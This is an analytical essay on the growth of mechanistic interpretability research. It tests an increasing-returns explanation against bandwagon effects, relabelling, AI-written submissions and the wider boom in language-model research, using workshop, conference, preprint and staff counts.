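# Why mechanistic interpretability grew: explanations other than increasing returns

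## What grew, and what an increasing-returns explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. Engineers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the network ends up following. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the research to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. The name also refers to the community that uses it, which began with a handful of people around 2020 and has grown very fast since. One explanation for the growth is increasing returns, the idea that each researcher who joined made the others more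 productive.

### One finding in detail

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Given the string A B A B, a good prediction is A, and researchers know in some detail how models arrive at it. Models use attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the third position, which holds an A, also carries the information that a B preceded it. At the final position, which holds a B, a head in a later layer finds the third position because it followed a B, and copies the A from there, which makes A more likely as the next token.

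This second head is called an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified such heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where nothing memorised in training can help. Induction heads are not designed but form in ordinary attention heads during training. Elhage and colleagues found them only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected for a mechanism that takes two steps.

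Experiments that disable parts of the model also support the explanation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level on synthetic sequences, while switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its ability but stayed above chance. The broader hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues, that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, rests on strong causal evidence in small models but mainly correlational evidence in large ones.

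Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, define "mechanistic interpretability" in its narrow technical sense as this kind of causal account of a network's intermediate steps. They found that people also use the term for any inspection of a model's internals, for whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, and for interpretability research in general. A count of the field's papers therefore depends on which meaning is used.

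### A short chronology

The community traces itself to March 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. Its six authors all worked at OpenAI and were studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative. The first was that networks are built of "features", directions in their internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits that a person can read as algorithms. The third was that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks. This third claim matters for increasing returns because one researcher's discovery about a circuit saves work for people studying other models only if the circuit recurs in them.

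According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set this work apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer. Several of the group then moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models, publishing their mathematical framework in December 2021 and the induction-head study in March 2022. An older academic community, NLP interpretability, was also studying the internals of language-processing models and had run a workshop since 2018. The two groups had little contact at first, partly because most mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums until mid-2023.

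At the start, Olah and colleagues had described an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron with several unrelated meanings makes any circuit through it hard to read, so in 2023 researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a longer list of mostly inactive, more interpretable features. Anthropic's results set off a burst of follow-up papers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters.

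The field's first workshop was at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. A second, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, drew over 600 attendees, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The third, at ICML 2026, received 801 submissions, up from 143 for the first, though some of that rise is relabelled or AI-written work. The workshop's program chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), mention the growth of AI research as a whole, the youth of the subfield and AI writing tools as likely contributors in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, but do not separate their effects.

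### What increasing returns means

Economists use a production function to describe how output depends on the number of people working. Let n be the number of researchers in a field and F(n) the useful results they produce together in a year. One more researcher adds F(n + 1) − F(n). Over any range of n, returns are increasing if this gain grows as n rises, constant if it stays the same, and diminishing if it shrinks.

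The table shows three imaginary fields that each produce 100 units of results with 100 researchers. Output follows F(n) = 100 × (n/100)^α, and only the exponent α differs. The figure in brackets is the gain from adding one more researcher.

| Researchers (n) | Diminishing returns (α = 0.8) | Constant returns (α = 1) | Increasing returns (α = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 (+0.80) | 100 (+1.00) | 100 (+1.30) |
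| 200 | 174 (+0.70) | 200 (+1.00) | 246 (+1.60) |
| 400 | 303 (+0.61) | 400 (+1.00) | 606 (+1.97) |

Both forces are easy to imagine in mechanistic interpretability. A researcher who writes good software for inspecting models, or works out a circuit that others can build on, lets the next researcher do more. But early researchers take the easiest problems, and people in a crowded field duplicate each other's work. Which force is stronger can change as the field grows, which is why the definition refers to a range.

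Studies of other fields give some idea of what to expect. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, related the number of new papers each year to the number of new authors in six fields, and found exponents from 0.78 for research on prions to 1.37 for the later years of quantum computing. Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, compared large and small subfields within a discipline and found exponents much closer to 1, with 1.01 in economics, 1.04 in physics and 1.07 in mathematics. At 1.07, a subfield with twice as many authors publishes about 5 per cent more papers per author. When Dong, Li and colleagues counted an author once for every paper rather than once overall, all three exponents fell below 1, so larger subfields no longer had an advantage.

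Paper counts are a poor measure of F(n) because they weight trivial and major papers equally. Still, strong increasing returns seem to be something to demonstrate for a field rather than assume.

### Why a field can grow without them

F(n) describes what researchers produce once they are in the field. The field grows when people enter it, and a person enters when the private reward, w(n, X), exceeds that of their best alternative. Here n is again the size of the field, and X stands for outside conditions such as the supply of grants or public interest in language models. The reward includes pay, the odds of publishing, standing among peers and the sense of doing something that matters.

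Growth can then happen in three ways. First, X may improve, drawing in people who would have stayed away before, regardless of the field's size. Second, w may rise with n because a larger field offers more jobs, supervisors and prestige. This is a bandwagon, in which entry attracts further entry without making anyone more productive. Third, w may rise with n because a larger field makes each member's research go better. Only this third way is growth through increasing returns.

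Saphra and Wiegreffe wryly describe the bandwagon: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. They also say that many NLP interpretability researchers adopted the mechanistic label to signal that they were part of the conversation, which makes the field appear larger even where the research stays the same. The burst of work on sparse autoencoders is harder to classify. It probably happened both because a new tool let people do research they could not do before and because people followed Anthropic's lead, since that was where the attention was.

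A growth curve cannot show whether increasing returns caused the growth. Suppose a new grant programme brings 100 people into a field, and every ten arrivals make it attractive enough to draw in four more. The 100 bring 40, the 40 bring 16, and the total approaches 100/(1 − 0.4), or about 167. The extra 67 come from feedback, but the total is the same whether better tools or a livelier job market attracted them. Increasing returns raise the average researcher's output, whereas a field can grow through a bandwagon even while everybody in it achieves a little less each year.

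An increasing-returns explanation of growth therefore claims that added researchers make others more productive, and that enough of this benefit reaches newcomers to change their decision about entering the field. The second claim can be false even when the first is true. Someone who publishes a widely used tool may help a hundred colleagues and get little for it, and a newcomer who could do excellent work in the field may still have a better offer elsewhere.

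Growth and returns were only loosely related across the six fields that Bettencourt and colleagues studied. Research on H5N1 bird flu grew rapidly after doctors identified the first human cases in Hong Kong in 1997. A decade later the number of authors was still rising fast, with no sign of levelling off, yet the exponent was 0.87, so doubling the number of new authors raised the number of new papers by only about 83 per cent. Fear of a pandemic drove the field's growth despite these diminishing returns.

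Research on cosmic strings, hypothetical defects left over from the early universe, comes close to the opposite case, increasing returns without growth. Its exponent was 1.13, but fewer new authors joined each year, most likely because astronomical measurements had come to favour a rival theory, cosmological inflation. The field was still growing, but more slowly. Inflation research had an exponent of 1.28, close to the 1.32 for carbon nanotubes, but its number of authors grew linearly for more than twenty years, while nanotube research grew rapidly.

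Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the growth in author numbers with an epidemic model, in which researchers pick up an idea through contact with those who already have it. The model fitted all six fields well, whether the exponent was above or below 1, so growth that looks contagious is not evidence of increasing returns. A high exponent is not conclusive either. In quantum computing it rose from 1.00 to 1.37 in the mid-1990s, after breakthroughs in algorithms and experiments, but they acknowledge that heavy funding and media attention may explain the high exponents there and in nanotubes. Funding can raise output per author while also bringing in new authors.

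### Three tests for a proposed cause

The growth curve alone is not enough to establish why the field grew, so increasing returns and the rival explanations all have to be tested against the same other kinds of evidence.

The simplest check on an explanation is whether the proposed cause came before the growth, allowing time for researchers to train. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated that researchers took between 1.4 and 5 years to go from meeting an idea to publishing on it. Mechanistic interpretability may be quicker, since a newcomer can start with a laptop and a small model, but a cause that appeared only months before a jump in papers is still a weak candidate. If increasing returns explain the growth, productivity should have risen before the new researchers it supposedly attracted entered the field. Timing is better for ruling causes out than for confirming them, because so much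 changed in AI during the same few years.

Evidence on composition shows whether the people a cause would have moved are the people who entered. If grants mattered most, many newcomers should have been funded by grants. If company hiring mattered most, many should have joined companies or trained for jobs there. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many early members came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, often because they believed that language models threatened human survival. Better research tools alone would not have attracted that group in particular. An increasing-returns account predicts newcomers who build on shared tools and earlier results, and who get more done than their predecessors did at the same career stage. A bandwagon could bring in many of the same people, so this evidence is less certain to distinguish the two explanations.

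A comparison tests whether similar fields without the proposed cause grew less. Inflation and cosmic strings are an unusually good pair to compare because both drew on the same kind of theoretical physicist, and about 15 per cent of the authors in either field had published in the other. When the measurements favoured inflation, its author numbers rose as recruitment to cosmic strings declined. For mechanistic interpretability, the natural comparison is NLP interpretability, which studied the same kind of model with overlapping methods. But relabelling can distort this comparison. When an NLP researcher adopts the mechanistic label for a paper, one field gains a paper and the other loses it, so the gap between them widens by two without any additional research.

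## Measuring the growth and removing relabelled and AI-written work

Nobody keeps a register of mechanistic interpretability researchers, so estimates of the field's growth rely on workshop submissions, conference papers, preprints or staff lists. They range from about 20 per cent a year for staff at AI safety organisations to well over 100 per cent a year for workshop papers. The paper counts also include established kinds of research relabelled as mechanistic interpretability and, increasingly, papers written by language models.

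### Submissions to the workshop

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions for ICML 2024, 320 for NeurIPS 2025 and 801 for ICML 2026, a 5.6-fold rise in about two years. Submissions respond quickly to interest in a field because authors can submit without a reviewer's approval, and the workshop has taken papers as short as four pages.

Submissions grew faster between the 2025 and 2026 editions than between those of 2024 and 2025, but the raw totals don't show this because the editions were unevenly spaced. The submission deadline was 29 May 2024 for the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) and 22 August 2025 for the second Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025). The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), an email to subscribers, gives 8 May 2026 as the next deadline. The first interval was therefore nearly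 15 months and the second only eight and a half. At an annual rate, submissions grew about 1.9-fold over the first interval and 3.6-fold over the second. AI coding agents had meanwhile become able to run many experiments with little help, which is one reason to look closely at what the later papers contain.

The entry rules also loosened. In 2024 the organisers refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted, though they allowed papers still under review elsewhere. By 2026 they welcomed papers that ICML had accepted for its main conference. Some of the 801 submissions would have been ineligible two years earlier, and the totals do not separate them.

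A more basic limitation is that the series starts in 2024, when the field was already growing fast. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), the announcement of the first edition, calls the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's academic legitimacy. The workshop figures are therefore little evidence of why people entered the field in 2021 or 2022. They also count papers, and one person can submit several. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report more than 600 attendees for 2025, which is better evidence that many people were interested, but a single attendance figure gives no growth rate.

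### Papers at the main conferences

The AI Safety Research Tracker counts papers that have passed peer review. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, it covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned the 2,328 safety papers to 17 subdomains. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers, or 28 per cent of the safety papers and 1.2 per cent of all accepted papers.

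The yearly totals for safety research imply that at least 495 of those 657 papers date from 2024 to 2026. The conferences accepted only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2022. At most about 60 of those can have been about interpretability, because adversarial robustness, the study of how models withstand inputs designed to fool them, was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022. Another 101 safety papers appeared in 2023, and the minimum of 495 assumes that all of them were about interpretability.

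That means an average of at most about 15 interpretability papers a year in 2019–2022 and at least 165 a year in 2024–2026, an increase of at least roughly elevenfold. Part of the increase reflects larger conferences, and the 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS. Laxer reviewing is unlikely to explain the growth, since acceptance rates at the three conferences stayed between 20 and 30 per cent.

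The tracker places a paper in its interpretability subdomain only if the model has already classed it as safety research. A study that reverse-engineers how a language model handles grammar could be classed as explainable AI or general capabilities instead. If authors begin to mention safety in their abstracts, the same kind of study may enter the count, so a change in how people present their work can look like growth. The subdomain also includes interpretability work that gives no causal account of a model's internal steps. The tracker's creators acknowledge that the boundary between safety and its neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and they publish the model's reasoning for each safety paper.

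Changes in where people publish also distort the count. The tracker leaves out the blogs and forums where the mechanistic community first published, so existing members of that community entered the count only when they began submitting to conferences. NLP interpretability researchers likewise entered it when they moved from language-processing conferences to ICML or NeurIPS. In both cases, the tracker records new papers even though no new researchers have joined the field.

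### A yearly count of preprints

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts preprints matching "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" or "probing" on arXiv, the online archive where machine-learning researchers commonly post their papers. Probing means training a small classifier to read a piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. The counts start earlier than the workshop and do not depend on conference acceptance.

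| Year | Matching preprints | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 34 | – |
| 2021 | 69 | about +100% |
| 2022 | 81 | +17% |
| 2023 | 125 | +54% |
| 2024 | 257 | +106% |
| 2025 | 657 | +156% |

The number of preprints in 2025 and the tracker's eight-year total of conference papers are both 657 by coincidence.

Interpretability preprints grew 9.5-fold from 2021 to 2025, and the pace rose every year after 2022. Over the same period, a separate count of AI safety preprints, which includes each paper only once, rose 10.9-fold, from 351 to 3,813. This suggests that interpretability grew about as fast as AI safety research in general, so whatever drove the growth may not have been specific to interpretability.

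Keyword counts depend on the search terms. An earlier version of the search included the bare word "interpretability" and returned papers from all over machine learning, so the compilers dropped that term. Counts for the remaining terms still change with fashion. A researcher who has studied attention heads for years enters the count when they first write "mechanistic interpretability" in an abstract, even if their experiments have not changed.

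### A count of people

A field grows when researchers enter it, so a headcount should be the best measure. A September 2025 list of technical AI safety organisations gives an estimated combined staff of 645 full-time equivalents. Ten of the organisations are labelled "interpretability", and they account for 122 of that total. Anthropic has 40 of these, the start-up Goodfire 29, Transluce 15 and David Bau's academic group 12. The other six have 26 between them.

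The compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The compiler put each organisation in one category, even if its research was varied. So all 40 people listed for Anthropic count towards interpretability, while all 30 listed for Google DeepMind count towards "miscellaneous" safety research, even though it has an interpretability team. The count of 122 could be too high or too low for the organisations it covers.

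The list's headcount is almost certainly too low for the field as a whole. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley, objected that the list counts employees of organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations, and that many people do such research elsewhere. The researcher also said the center had about 18 technical staff, while the list had 10. A doctoral student in an ordinary computer science department who studies circuits in neural networks would not appear on the list.

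The list is also a poor guide to growth, because it gives only one staff figure per organisation. Adding up the interpretability groups by founding year gives 40 people in 2021, 57 in 2022, 65 in 2023 and 122 in 2024, but this assumes that Anthropic had all 40 of its people in the year it opened and that no group hired anyone after its founding year. The compiler's own curve for all technical AI safety staff rises by 21 per cent a year between 2010 and 2025.

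### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | What it counts | Growth | What it is best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop submissions | Papers that authors chose to send | 5.6-fold, 2024 to 2026 | Recent interest in the field |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Interpretability papers at three conferences | At least about elevenfold, from the 2019–2022 average to the 2024–2026 average | Acceptance by mainstream machine learning |
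| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | Preprints that match three terms | 9.5-fold, 2021 to 2025 | The timing of growth, year by year |
| 2025 headcount | Staff at AI safety organisations | 21 per cent a year, all technical safety | The number of dedicated jobs |

At 21 per cent a year, staff numbers would rise about 1.5-fold in two years, against 5.6-fold for workshop submissions. The two figures describe different people, so dividing one by the other cannot show that each researcher became almost four times as productive, which would look like strong evidence for increasing returns. Only about a quarter of the tracker's safety papers have a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth in papers could come from researchers whom the headcount never included.

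The counts of papers also overlap. A single project can appear as a preprint, then as a workshop submission, and a year later as a conference paper. The counts can be checked against one another, but adding them together would count some work three times. They also differ in timing, because a newcomer can get into the workshop within months, while getting into a conference takes a longer review cycle and sometimes a second attempt.

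None of them gives both the number of researchers and the value of their results for the same group over several years, which a direct test of increasing returns needs. They all show that interpretability research expanded greatly, with much of the expansion after 2023. It is harder to tell how much of that expansion is additional research.

### Old research under a new name

The table shows how a count of the field would change under each of the four senses of "mechanistic" that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish.

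| Sense | What a count would include | Consequence for the count |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Causal accounts of how a network's intermediate steps turn its input into its output | Leaves out studies that only correlate internal activity with certain inputs |
| Broad technical | Any description of a network's weights or internal activity | Brings in NLP interpretability research from 2016 onwards |
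| Narrow cultural | Whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces | Depends on who the authors are, whatever their methods |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Makes the field as large as interpretability itself |

The count rises if people use the term more broadly each year, and stricter definitions lower it. Some researchers reserve the term for explanations that trace the complete causal path from a model's input to its output, which would exclude most early mechanistic work. Even the work on induction heads would not qualify, because induction heads explain only part of the path. A full explanation would also have to cover how the model detects that a sequence repeats and how it turns the copied information into a prediction.

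The label spread easily because two communities were already doing similar work. NLP researchers had been analysing linguistic structure inside neural networks since at least 2016, before the transformer design behind today's language models existed. Their BlackboxNLP workshop, founded in 2018, quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020, the year the Circuits thread began, the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

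Tracing circuits was a departure from earlier work in computer vision, but much less so in language research. When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already studying attention heads, single neurons and the information in each layer. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' goals and methods directly continued this older research, and that culture was what set the new community apart.

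The boundary between mechanistic interpretability and other interpretability work had little to do with technique, as activation patching shows. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that part of the model has a causal role in the answer. Two groups applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. In an influential 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited it to ROME, a later paper on editing the facts that a model has stored. He classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but ROME as something else. Similarly, NLP researchers had been using sparse coding to find interpretable features since 2018, five years before sparse autoencoders became the mechanistic community's main interest. Saliency methods, from which Olah had wanted to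 distinguish circuit research, are also back among the methods that mechanistic researchers use.

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the label's spread among NLP interpretability researchers to the newer community's energy and resources. Both come from NLP interpretability, so they were well placed to see this happen but also had a stake in the credit their community received. They draw on historical evidence from papers, guides and public disputes, and do not estimate how many researchers or papers changed labels. They credit the mechanistic community with much of the recent growth in interpretability and do not think relabelling explains all of it.

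The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted relabelled research from the start. The announcement *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* invited anything that improved the principled understanding of a model's internals, even if it was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. A year later, the organisers asked for research that uses the internal states of neural networks to understand them, which is close to the broad technical sense of the term. This was a sensible way to bring two communities together, but it means we can't use the number of submissions to distinguish new researchers from established ones who have found a new venue.

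### Counting by method

A count that ignored the name and looked at what researchers did would expose relabelling. Let M be the number of papers that use a given set of methods, and s the share of those papers that call themselves mechanistic interpretability. The number of papers carrying the label is then

L = M × s,

as long as every labelled paper uses one of the methods. Growth in L is growth in M multiplied by growth in s.

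As an invented example, suppose 200 papers used these methods in 2021 and 10 per cent of them carried the label, giving 20 labelled papers. Suppose 400 papers used the methods in 2025 and 60 per cent carried the label, giving 240. A count of labelled papers would show twelvefold growth, although research using the methods had only doubled. The other factor of six would come from the rise in the share of papers carrying the label.

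To do this for the real field, someone would have to choose a list of methods and apply it to every year. They would also have to include the ACL's conferences as well as the machine-learning ones, or a researcher who changed venue would still look like a newcomer. A keyword search would not be enough, because people use different names for closely related techniques. For example, the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop grouped activation patching with interchange interventions, causal tracing and path patching. A human reader or a language model would need to judge from the text what the experiment did. The tracker's published code could be a starting point, with its question about safety replaced by one about methods.

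Choosing the list of methods is the difficult part. A list from 2020 would understate growth by missing newer techniques, while a list from 2026 would overstate it because some of its methods did not exist at the start. Describing the methods broadly would reduce the problem. For example, "rewrites internal activity as a set of sparse features" covers both the 2018 work on word representations and the sparse autoencoders of 2023.

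Even a good method count would include rediscovery, where newcomers unknowingly repeat earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which leaves new entrants unaware of earlier results. Unlike relabelling, rediscovery takes effort by additional people, so a measure of entry should include it. But it adds little to what the field knows, and a field with a lot of it is closer to diminishing returns than to increasing ones.

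### Papers written by AI

AI writing also inflates the later counts. The workshop's program chairs read hundreds of abstracts for the 2026 edition and, despite their expertise, often could not tell what a paper claimed after reading its abstract three times. They then ran every submission and review from all three editions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram divides a document into chunks, estimates the probability that each chunk contains AI-written text, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its chunks that Pangram flags.

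The chairs borrowed this procedure from the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026), whose organisers had checked its reliability by running it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT. None of the papers scored 50 per cent or more. In a test with ten passages, Pangram flagged those that a language model had written from a one-sentence plan, but none that a model had only proofread or copy-edited. It also did not flag passages in which a model had written 20 per cent of the text or less.

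A high score still overstates how much of a paper AI wrote, because a chunk of 250 to 350 words counts in full even if a person wrote part of it. When the NeurIPS organisers used chunks of about 100 words, the proportion of position papers scoring at least 90 per cent fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent. Some of that fall came from a loss of sensitivity, since the smaller chunks also lowered the average score of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT from 100 to 91 per cent.

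At the interpretability workshop, text flagged as AI-written became more common with each edition. Papers that the chairs or reviewers rejected contained the most of it, and papers with high AI scores were accepted much less often. Over 90 per cent of the 2026 spotlight papers, the top tier of accepted work, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged.

The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions (about 7 per cent) before review. Automatic screens flagged abstracts with high AI scores and bibliographies with invented references, and one chair then looked at every flagged paper. The chairs rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or egregious fabrication, so 59 is a cautious count of the submissions that added nothing. Removing them leaves 742 and lowers growth since 2024 from 5.6-fold to 5.2-fold, assuming that the first edition had no such papers.

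Counting only accepted papers remains a useful filter, though a weaker one than in 2024, because AI has affected the reviews as well. In 2026 Pangram flagged the whole text of 17 per cent of reviews as AI-generated. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average score of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human ones. For the 24 such papers where the chairs could compare both kinds of review, the AI-generated reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher.

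Discarding every paper with a high AI score would overcorrect. Pangram analyses prose, so its score doesn't show whether a person designed the experiment and understood the result. A researcher who writes poor English may do excellent work and use a model to draft the paper.

The size of the correction depends on the cut-off. In the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, 43.7 per cent of sampled 2026 submissions scored at least 50 per cent, up from 5.6 per cent a year earlier, while 9.3 per cent scored at least 90 per cent. If the interpretability workshop had the same proportions in 2026 and no such papers in 2024, removing submissions that scored at least 50 per cent would leave 451 and 3.2-fold growth, while removing only those that scored at least 90 per cent would leave about 727 and 5.1-fold growth. The workshop's own proportions may well differ, so these figures only illustrate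 how large the correction could be.

AI assistance complicates the case for increasing returns even where the research is good. A researcher who uses a coding agent to finish in a month what once took a year has become far more productive, but the agent would have helped just as much if nobody else had joined the field. Higher output per researcher in 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence that researchers made one another more productive.

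### Papers with a single author

The share of submissions with a single author is another way to estimate the effect. It rose from about 9 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2026, which the chairs put at roughly 200 papers.

| | 2024 | 2026 | Added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 143 | 801 | 658 | 5.6-fold |
| Solo-authored | about 13 | about 200 | about 187 | about 15-fold |
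| Two or more authors | about 130 | about 601 | about 471 | 4.6-fold |

Solo papers accounted for 187 of the 658 added submissions, or 28 per cent. Excluding solo papers, submissions grew about 4.6-fold instead of 5.6-fold. If exactly 24 per cent of the 801 submissions in 2026 were solo papers, there were 192 of them, which lowers their share of the increase to 27 per cent and raises the growth without them to 4.7-fold.

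Removing all solo papers also removes those by people who really did work alone, but a milder correction gives the same growth rate. If solo papers had kept their 2024 share of 9 per cent, the 601 co-authored papers of 2026 would have been part of a total of about 660, which is again 4.6 times 143. By this estimate, about 60 solo papers would have been expected in 2026, and the other 140 or so are surplus.

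The chairs found that solo papers contain more AI-generated text than the average submission. The position-paper organisers at NeurIPS treated several solo submissions by the same person as a reason for closer scrutiny. The surge extends beyond interpretability. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which covers the whole discipline, saw a 13-fold increase in single-author papers in one year and has introduced quotas for authors.

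Still, solo authorship is only a rough proxy for AI writing. Some solo authors are students or independent researchers who wrote every word themselves, and a measure of growth should include them. Others used AI to carry out a sound project that would previously have needed a collaborator. The correction also leaves in AI-written papers that list two or three authors.

Repeat submissions give a rough estimate of how many people were first authors. In 2024, about 6 per cent of submissions came from someone who was first author on more than one. By 2026 this had reached 19 per cent, or about 152 papers, and the most prolific person was first author on six. If each repeat author submitted between two and six papers, the 801 submissions in 2026 had between about 675 and 725 different first authors, roughly five times the nearly 140 in 2024. Most of the workshop's growth therefore came from additional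 people, whatever the quality of their work, and little of it from prolific individuals.

### The corrected growth

For growth from 2024 to 2026, 4.6-fold is a better starting point than 5.6-fold because it excludes the most suspicious part of the increase without dismissing all work written with AI. It is still more likely to be too high than too low, since it isn't adjusted for looser entry rules or for co-authored papers that a model wrote.

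Relabelling would lower it further only if relabelled work made up a growing share of submissions. With a share r₂₄ in 2024 and r₂₆ in 2026, the corrected growth is

4.6 × (1 − r₂₆) / (1 − r₂₄).

The growth is still 4.6-fold if the share was 20 per cent in both years, but falls to 3.6-fold if the share rose from 10 to 30 per cent. Nobody has measured the share in either year, but it may have changed little, because the workshop welcomed neighbouring kinds of research from its first edition. Relabelling could have had a much larger effect before 2024, when the name was spreading from one community to the other. Checking against the method count is therefore more important for the 9.5-fold rise in preprints since 2021 than for the workshop figures.

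## Subtracting the growth of language-model research

Machine learning turned from images to language within a few years. Naomi Saphra's analysis of ICML 2020, cited by Saphra and Wiegreffe, found that over three times as many papers referred to the leading computer vision conference as to any ACL (computational linguistics) conference. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found language-model keywords in 13 per cent of the papers that ICLR accepted in 2022 and 30 per cent of those it accepted in 2024. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), published on a personal website, puts the figure for 2026 at 42 per cent, using a looser count that also includes other large general-purpose models.

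This shift could explain the growth of mechanistic interpretability without increasing returns. Researchers moved to language models because the models had become useful and famous, and every topic that studies them gained people, including interpretability. If the shift explains all of the growth, interpretability should have grown about as fast as language-model research, neighbouring topics should have grown similarly, and the growth should have followed the boom.

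### General expansion and share growth

The number of papers in a field, F, is the number of papers in some larger body of research, N, multiplied by the field's share of it, s. Growth over a period is therefore

F₁/F₀ = (N₁/N₀) × (s₁/s₀).

The N₁/N₀ part is the baseline, the growth the field would have shown by merely keeping pace with the larger body. The rest is share growth. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each part can have a percentage of the total:

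ln(F₁/F₀) = ln(N₁/N₀) + ln(s₁/s₀).

According to the tracker, accepted papers across all of AI safety at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, while all accepted papers rose from 4,998 to 12,249. The table gives each growth factor with its natural logarithm in brackets.

| Period | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 2.10 (0.74) | 1.32 (0.28) | 1.59 (0.46) |
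| 2023 to 2024 | 3.66 (1.30) | 1.35 (0.30) | 2.72 (1.00) |
| 2024 to 2025 | 2.01 (0.70) | 1.38 (0.32) | 1.46 (0.38) |
| 2022 to 2025 | 15.5 (2.74) | 2.45 (0.90) | 6.32 (1.84) |

The growth of language-model research accounts for about a third of mechanistic interpretability's logarithmic growth (0.90 of 2.74). The other two thirds came from growth in mechanistic interpretability's share of that research. Language-model research grew steadily, but more than half of the growth in share came between 2023 and 2024.

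Conference growth accounts for about a third of the logarithmic growth in safety papers, but this does not mean it accounts for a third of the added papers. There were 696 more safety papers in 2025 than in 2022. If safety had only kept its 2022 share, it would have had about 118 papers in 2025, a gain of 70. If its share had grown but the conferences had not, it would have gained about 256. The remaining 370 exist only because both grew, and there is no principled way to divide them between the two causes by subtraction. Logarithms avoid this problem by comparing growth rates.

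For interpretability alone, the tracker's totals allow a rough estimate of how much growth came from the general increase in accepted papers. Accepted interpretability papers grew at least elevenfold between 2019–2022 and 2024–2026, while the yearly average of all accepted papers rose 2.75-fold. Interpretability's share of all papers therefore rose at least fourfold, and the general increase accounts for at most 42 per cent of its growth on a logarithmic scale.

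The same calculation leaves less unexplained at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, where submissions rose 5.6-fold, or about 2.4-fold a year. Submissions to ICLR, a mainstream conference, rose from 11,603 for 2025 to 19,525 for 2026, or 1.7-fold in a year (ICLR, 2026). Growth at that rate accounts for 59 per cent of the workshop's growth. Accepted papers at ICLR grew more slowly, from 2,260 in 2024 to 5,357 in 2026, and using them as the baseline lowers the share to 49 per cent. So roughly half or more of the workshop's growth since 2024 is what any machine-learning venue might have seen.

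### Language-model papers as the baseline

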